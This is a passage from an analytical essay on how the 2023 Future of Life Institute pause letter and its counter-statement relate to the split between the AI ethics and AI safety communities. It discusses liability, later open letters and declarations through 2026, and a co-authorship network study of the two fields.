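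Liability has an advantage over fixed rules when regulators know less than the companies do. LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, argues that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap and effective ones. LawAI would let developers, users and intermediaries divide or waive liability by contract, except where somebody outside the contract is harmed. The exception covers a case like that of Hugging Face, which was not part of OpenAI's test. The four would probably object to letting contracts settle the other cases, since a person who clicks "accept" on a chatbot's terms has little power to negotiate.

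Lawsuits are much less useful against the disasters FLI feared most. As an invented example, a company worth $500 billion might plan a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected bill is only $500 million. If it cares only about lawsuits, it will refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would remove the danger completely, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected damage. This is the best reason to have rules that apply before a test begins. This reason does not apply to the Kenyan labelers, because OpenAI could easily have afforded to pay them more. Their difficulty was that OpenAI could say they worked for somebody else.

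## Whether the exchange hardened the split between AI ethics and AI safety

FLI and the researchers who wrote the counter-statement both wanted companies to be liable for what their products do, but they did not campaign for it together. Their exchange was one of the most public clashes between AI ethics and AI safety, though not the first. Less than three months later, some members of the two communities signed a joint statement.

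### Relations before March 2023

In 2019 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, urged people working on the near-term and long-term effects of AI to bridge the gap between the two groups. Häggström cites them for the point that there is no sharp boundary between the two fields. Their appeal shows that the gap existed before the 2023 letter.

By late 2022 Gebru was openly hostile to the movement behind much of AI safety. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) described effective altruists as an overwhelmingly white and male group with "alarming levels of influence". She argued that their ideology was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. WIRED published the essay on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT and sixteen weeks before the date on FLI's letter. The counter-statement's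 attack on longtermism condensed an argument she had already made, which the TESCREAL paper expanded in 2024.

The same month, Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing who had taken leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, gave a talk in Austin. He said the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the feuding Judean rebels in a Monty Python film. He admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. So even a prominent computer scientist could be unaware of the hostility until he began working on AI safety, when he noticed it quickly.

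Häggström thinks that Aaronson exaggerated and that the hostility is mostly on one side. He had expected each community to accuse the other of taking all the attention, but he found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics. The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about the ethicists' work, only about being told to stop their own.

Aaronson belongs mainly to AI safety, and his acquaintances are not a random sample. Even if he is right about who complains, safety researchers may not be more tolerant. They may complain less because journalists and ministers already listen to them, or because they don't read work in AI ethics. A few weeks after Aaronson's talk, Scott Alexander pleaded for an alliance, which shows that at least some people sympathetic to AI safety wanted better relations.

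### The two letters of May 2023

According to Häggström, complaints about distraction surged after the pause letter and a second open letter that spring. The Center for AI Safety released the second, its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May. It warned about extinction, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The organizers kept it short so that people who disagreed about other AI risks could still sign, and they hoped it would "open up discussion".

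Bender answered the same day. She wrote that when "AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'", people should pull off their masks, as the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo does (Goudarzi, 2023). She thought the "AI bros" wanted to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, biased systems and the pollution of the information people rely on.

In March she had found things to agree with in FLI's letter, which proposed watermarking and liability and raised concerns about propaganda. The extinction statement contained one claim and no proposals, so critics of that claim had nothing else in it to endorse. The suspicion that warnings work as advertising had fitted FLI's letter poorly, because FLI was asking companies to stop. It fitted the extinction statement, which company executives signed and which requested no specific action from their companies. If relations worsened in 2023, the extinction statement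 may have done as much damage as FLI's letter.

Gebru had signed a different letter earlier that month. The American media reform group Free Press announced it in *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). The sixteen signatories were women and nonbinary experts, many from poorer countries, and included Safiya Noble of the Center on Race and Digital Justice and Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. They objected that the news media relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI, and they asked journalists and policymakers to consult the communities that AI harms most.

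Their main example was Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and was warning about digital intelligence in newspaper profiles. He had dismissed concerns that many of the sixteen had raised, and they called his remarks the latest in a long history of ignoring alarms from "anyone who is not a masculine tech executive". This was also personal for Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of language models.

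The announcement does not mention FLI's letter. It refers to the profiles of Hinton and to a White House meeting the week before with the heads of technology companies. The sixteen were angry about whom the press and the government listened to, and would have had the same reason to be if FLI had never published anything.

### Gebru and the safety researchers on one list

In June 2023, members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published a statement on AI harms and policy during their annual meeting in Chicago. VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatories at first, and the list later passed 250. The signatories mention inaccurate or biased software that denies people lifesaving healthcare, and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They argue that years of research have already produced tools for designing, auditing or resisting AI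 systems, and ask policymakers to use them.

Gebru signed, as did Joy Buolamwini, her co-author on the 2018 study of facial recognition. Several people who work on catastrophic risk also signed, including David Krueger, then at Cambridge, and Andrew Critch, who published a scenario of AI catastrophe with Stuart Russell that year. So did Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called for a bridge in 2019, and Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to start.

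The list also includes people directly connected to FLI's letter. Brian Christian and Zachary Kenton had each written or co-written a work cited in its first footnote, and Kenton's name is among the letter's early signatures. Ricardo Baeza-Yates had also signed it. Less than three months after the counter-statement, Gebru supported the same public appeal as some of the people whose signatures had dismayed her.

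They could all sign because the text leaves out what they disagreed about. It never mentions extinction or superhuman machines. It refers to harms from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which a safety researcher can read as including future models and Gebru can read as a reminder that simple software hurts people too. Signing also required little of them. Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major are not on the list, but nothing in the text conflicts with their views, so their absence is weak evidence of disagreement.

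Alondra Nelson, one of the better-known signatories and a former leader of White House science policy under President Biden, explicitly supported both kinds of work. On Twitter, she quoted a working group she belonged to, whose members agreed that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat.

### FLI's later coalitions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s October 2023 letter with the youth group Encode Justice covered both present harms and emerging threats. Two years later, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* listed its concerns before demanding a ban. The list begins with people becoming economically obsolete, continues with lost freedom, civil liberties and dignity, and ends with extinction.

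The broadest of these texts is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is dated to a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 and came out in March. It repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence, but much of the rest could have come from FLI's critics:

- Companies must describe honestly what their systems can and cannot do.
- Nobody may use AI as a "liability shield", and those who build or deploy a system are legally responsible for its defects.
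- Chatbots must identify themselves as nonhuman and must not claim experiences they lack.
- People should be able to have their personal data deleted from training sets.

The preamble includes a warning about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Torres had said much the same about transhumanists, whom they counted among the influences on AI safety.

FLI had therefore moved a long way toward the counter-statement's demands, at least in its stated positions. We can't tell how much the counter-statement contributed to this, because FLI also wanted support from unions, parents and churches. An organization that needs the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA or the American Federation of Teachers has other reasons to write about honesty, children and work.

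The declaration does not mention racial or gender bias, discrimination, the energy that AI uses, or the people who label data, which are among the oldest concerns of AI ethics. Omitting them may have been necessary for FLI to attract both the left and the right, from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. FAccT's statement had similarly attracted both the ethics and safety communities by leaving out extinction.

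Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a notable critic of AI safety, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in 2026, as did Tegmark, Russell and Bengio. Häggström reports that in 2023 she had dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She may not have changed her mind about the risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want to stop companies from spending billions on it, and most of the declaration is about other things.

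The table compares some prominent people from both communities. "Not listed" means only that a name does not appear, since FLI may never have asked some of them to sign.

| | FAccT statement, 2023 | Pro-Human declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Signed | Not listed |
| Joy Buolamwini | Signed | Not listed |
| Emily Bender | Not listed | Not listed |
| Margaret Mitchell | Not listed | Not listed |
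| Meredith Whittaker | Not listed | Signed |
| David Krueger | Signed | Signed |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Signed | Signed |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Signed | Signed |

Krueger, Hadfield-Menell and Yampolskiy, who signed both FAccT's statement and FLI's declaration, all work on AI safety. This fits Häggström's impression that safety researchers are more willing to support ethics researchers' causes than ethics researchers are to support theirs. But signing the declaration meant endorsing a ban on superintelligence, which required ethics researchers to accept that superintelligence is worth banning, while signing the statement required no concession from safety researchers.

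### The critics who stayed apart

Bender has not changed her position. In 2025 she and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. In an interview about the book on KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, the host explained that they write about "boosters", who expect AI to bring about a utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to lead to social collapse and extinction. Bender then repeated her objection that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, both groups are wrong to treat it as one, and a doomer who asks for regulation is still spreading the idea that helps companies sell their products.

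On this view, a politician who takes up existential risk is a lost ally. Senator Bernie Sanders has spent his career focused on corporate power and the treatment of workers, which also matter to Gebru and her co-authors. In December 2025 he warned in *The Guardian* that AI threatened civilization, and Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, ran a piece saying he had fallen for "Doomer Gloom". He later hosted a panel with Tegmark on the existential threat of AI. Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to criticizing the panel, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026).

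Bender's comments to the BBC that month, which Tech Policy Lab reported, resembled what she had written about monsters three years earlier. Technology leaders replied in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* that they were only warning people about what was coming, and that safety was a priority now and later.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decisions, objects to longtermist reasoning even though it accepts that long-term risks are serious. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They thought longtermist reasoning prevented this, because its calculations let even a small chance of extinction outweigh any present harm. Someone who believes that basic rights can't be traded away can't assign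 them a value in such a calculation. They concluded that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" as long as such methods dominate.

They are right about that calculation, and it would be frustrating to negotiate with anyone who relied on it. But many people in AI safety don't rely on it. Shulman and Thornley counted only ordinary benefits to living Americans, and Häggström now prefers to argue that AI might soon kill everyone alive. Neither argument automatically makes present harms negligible. Both still weigh costs and benefits, so they would not satisfy a critic who rejects that way of thinking about rights altogether.

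Loi and colleagues also described a route to catastrophe that they think longtermists neglect. They argued that human rights violations weaken democracy, which leaves society unable to coordinate and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had proposed similar pathways in a 2022 paper that FLI cited. AlgorithmWatch's position is therefore closer to Dori-Hacohen's than to Bender's, since it treats the future danger as real and present harms as a cause of it.

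By September 2026 the argument had spread well beyond researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in a widely read post and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Within days, two critics of the industry, writing in magazines of the American left, disagreed about whether to believe its warnings. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour wrote that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment.

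### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at how thousands of researchers work together, whereas open letters show what a few well-known people were willing to sign. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

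The researchers classified a paper as safety if it contained only safety terms, ethics if it contained only ethics terms, and mixed if it contained both. They labeled authors the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. For the study of collaboration, they excluded everyone with a single paper, which left 4,564 people.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. They also measured how many steps separate researchers, counting co-authors as one step apart and people who share a co-author as at most two. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

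However, 51% of the 4,564 authors counted as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with a field in which four out of five collaborations stay on one side. Roytburg and Miller report two other figures that help explain this: 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations between the two sides, there must then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, stay on one side. This calculation includes only safety and ethics researchers, with no third group for the mixed authors.

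The same calculation reproduces the results they got after removing the best-connected authors, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. They must have either left the mixed authors out of this figure or assigned each one to a side. If they left them out, 83.1% describes only the half of the researchers who had never combined the subjects. Otherwise, some of the collaborations on either side are between people who have worked on both.

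The labeling method also creates some of the separation. Two people who write a safety paper together both get a safety score from it, which makes their labels more alike. If labels were unrelated to collaboration, about half of these collaborations would be between people on the same side. The true figure is probably well above half, since the labeling is unlikely to explain the whole gap of more than thirty points, but 83.1% overstates it.

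The distances between researchers are even less dramatic:

| Share of pairs within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers form a fairly dense network, while ethics researchers are scattered, perhaps because they come from more disciplines. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for the two communities shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

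Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. But with shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist in any network of the same shape.

The study's safety terms include "interpretability", "human feedback" and "jailbreaking". An engineer can work on all three without a view on superintelligence, so the "safety" researchers in this study are not necessarily people who fear extinction, either. The study is better evidence that researchers specialize than that they dislike one another. It even mentions "broad support" for the 2023 call for a pause as a sign of what the two communities have in common, although the counter-statement objected to the letter that made that call.

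The study's collaboration figures combine all six years, so they can't show whether anything changed after March 2023. Someone with the same data could label authors by what they published before 2023 and see how often the two groups wrote together in each later year. A fall would not be conclusive, because both fields grew after ChatGPT's release and newcomers with one or two papers have usually had time for only one subject. Work on many papers published in 2023 also began before the letter.

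### Caused, hardened or made visible

The exchange did not cause the split, since Gebru's essay and Aaronson's joke both came months earlier. It is harder to tell whether the exchange hardened the split, because the pause letter came out two weeks after GPT-4 and two months before the extinction statement, and any of the three could have driven people apart.

Judging by what they said before and after the exchange, none of the main participants clearly became less willing to cooperate because of it. Gebru thought effective altruism was dangerous in November 2022 and longtermism was dangerous in March 2023, but she still signed a statement alongside safety researchers that June. Bender was already mocking the "fantasies of the techbros" the day after FLI's letter became public, so her later talk of monsters and doomers is not much harsher. FLI moved toward its critics on liability and honest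 marketing, though it also went from asking for a six-month pause to asking for a ban.

There is stronger evidence that the exchange made the split visible than that it hardened it. In 2022 a leading computer scientist could mistake the two fields for one. After the pause letter, Reuters covered the quarrel, and by June 2023 the editors of *Nature* had taken a side. The obvious story for reporters was that experts had disowned a campaign that cited them, but this was too simple, because other cited authors supported the letter.

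Publicity may itself have hardened the split. A student who first hears of AI ethics and AI safety as enemies may choose one and avoid the other, even if older researchers in the two fields still talk to each other. The surge of complaints that Häggström noted fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people complained more because the press was writing more about extinction. Testing whether publicity had this effect would require asking researchers who entered either field after 2023 how they chose it and whether they would work with people from the other.
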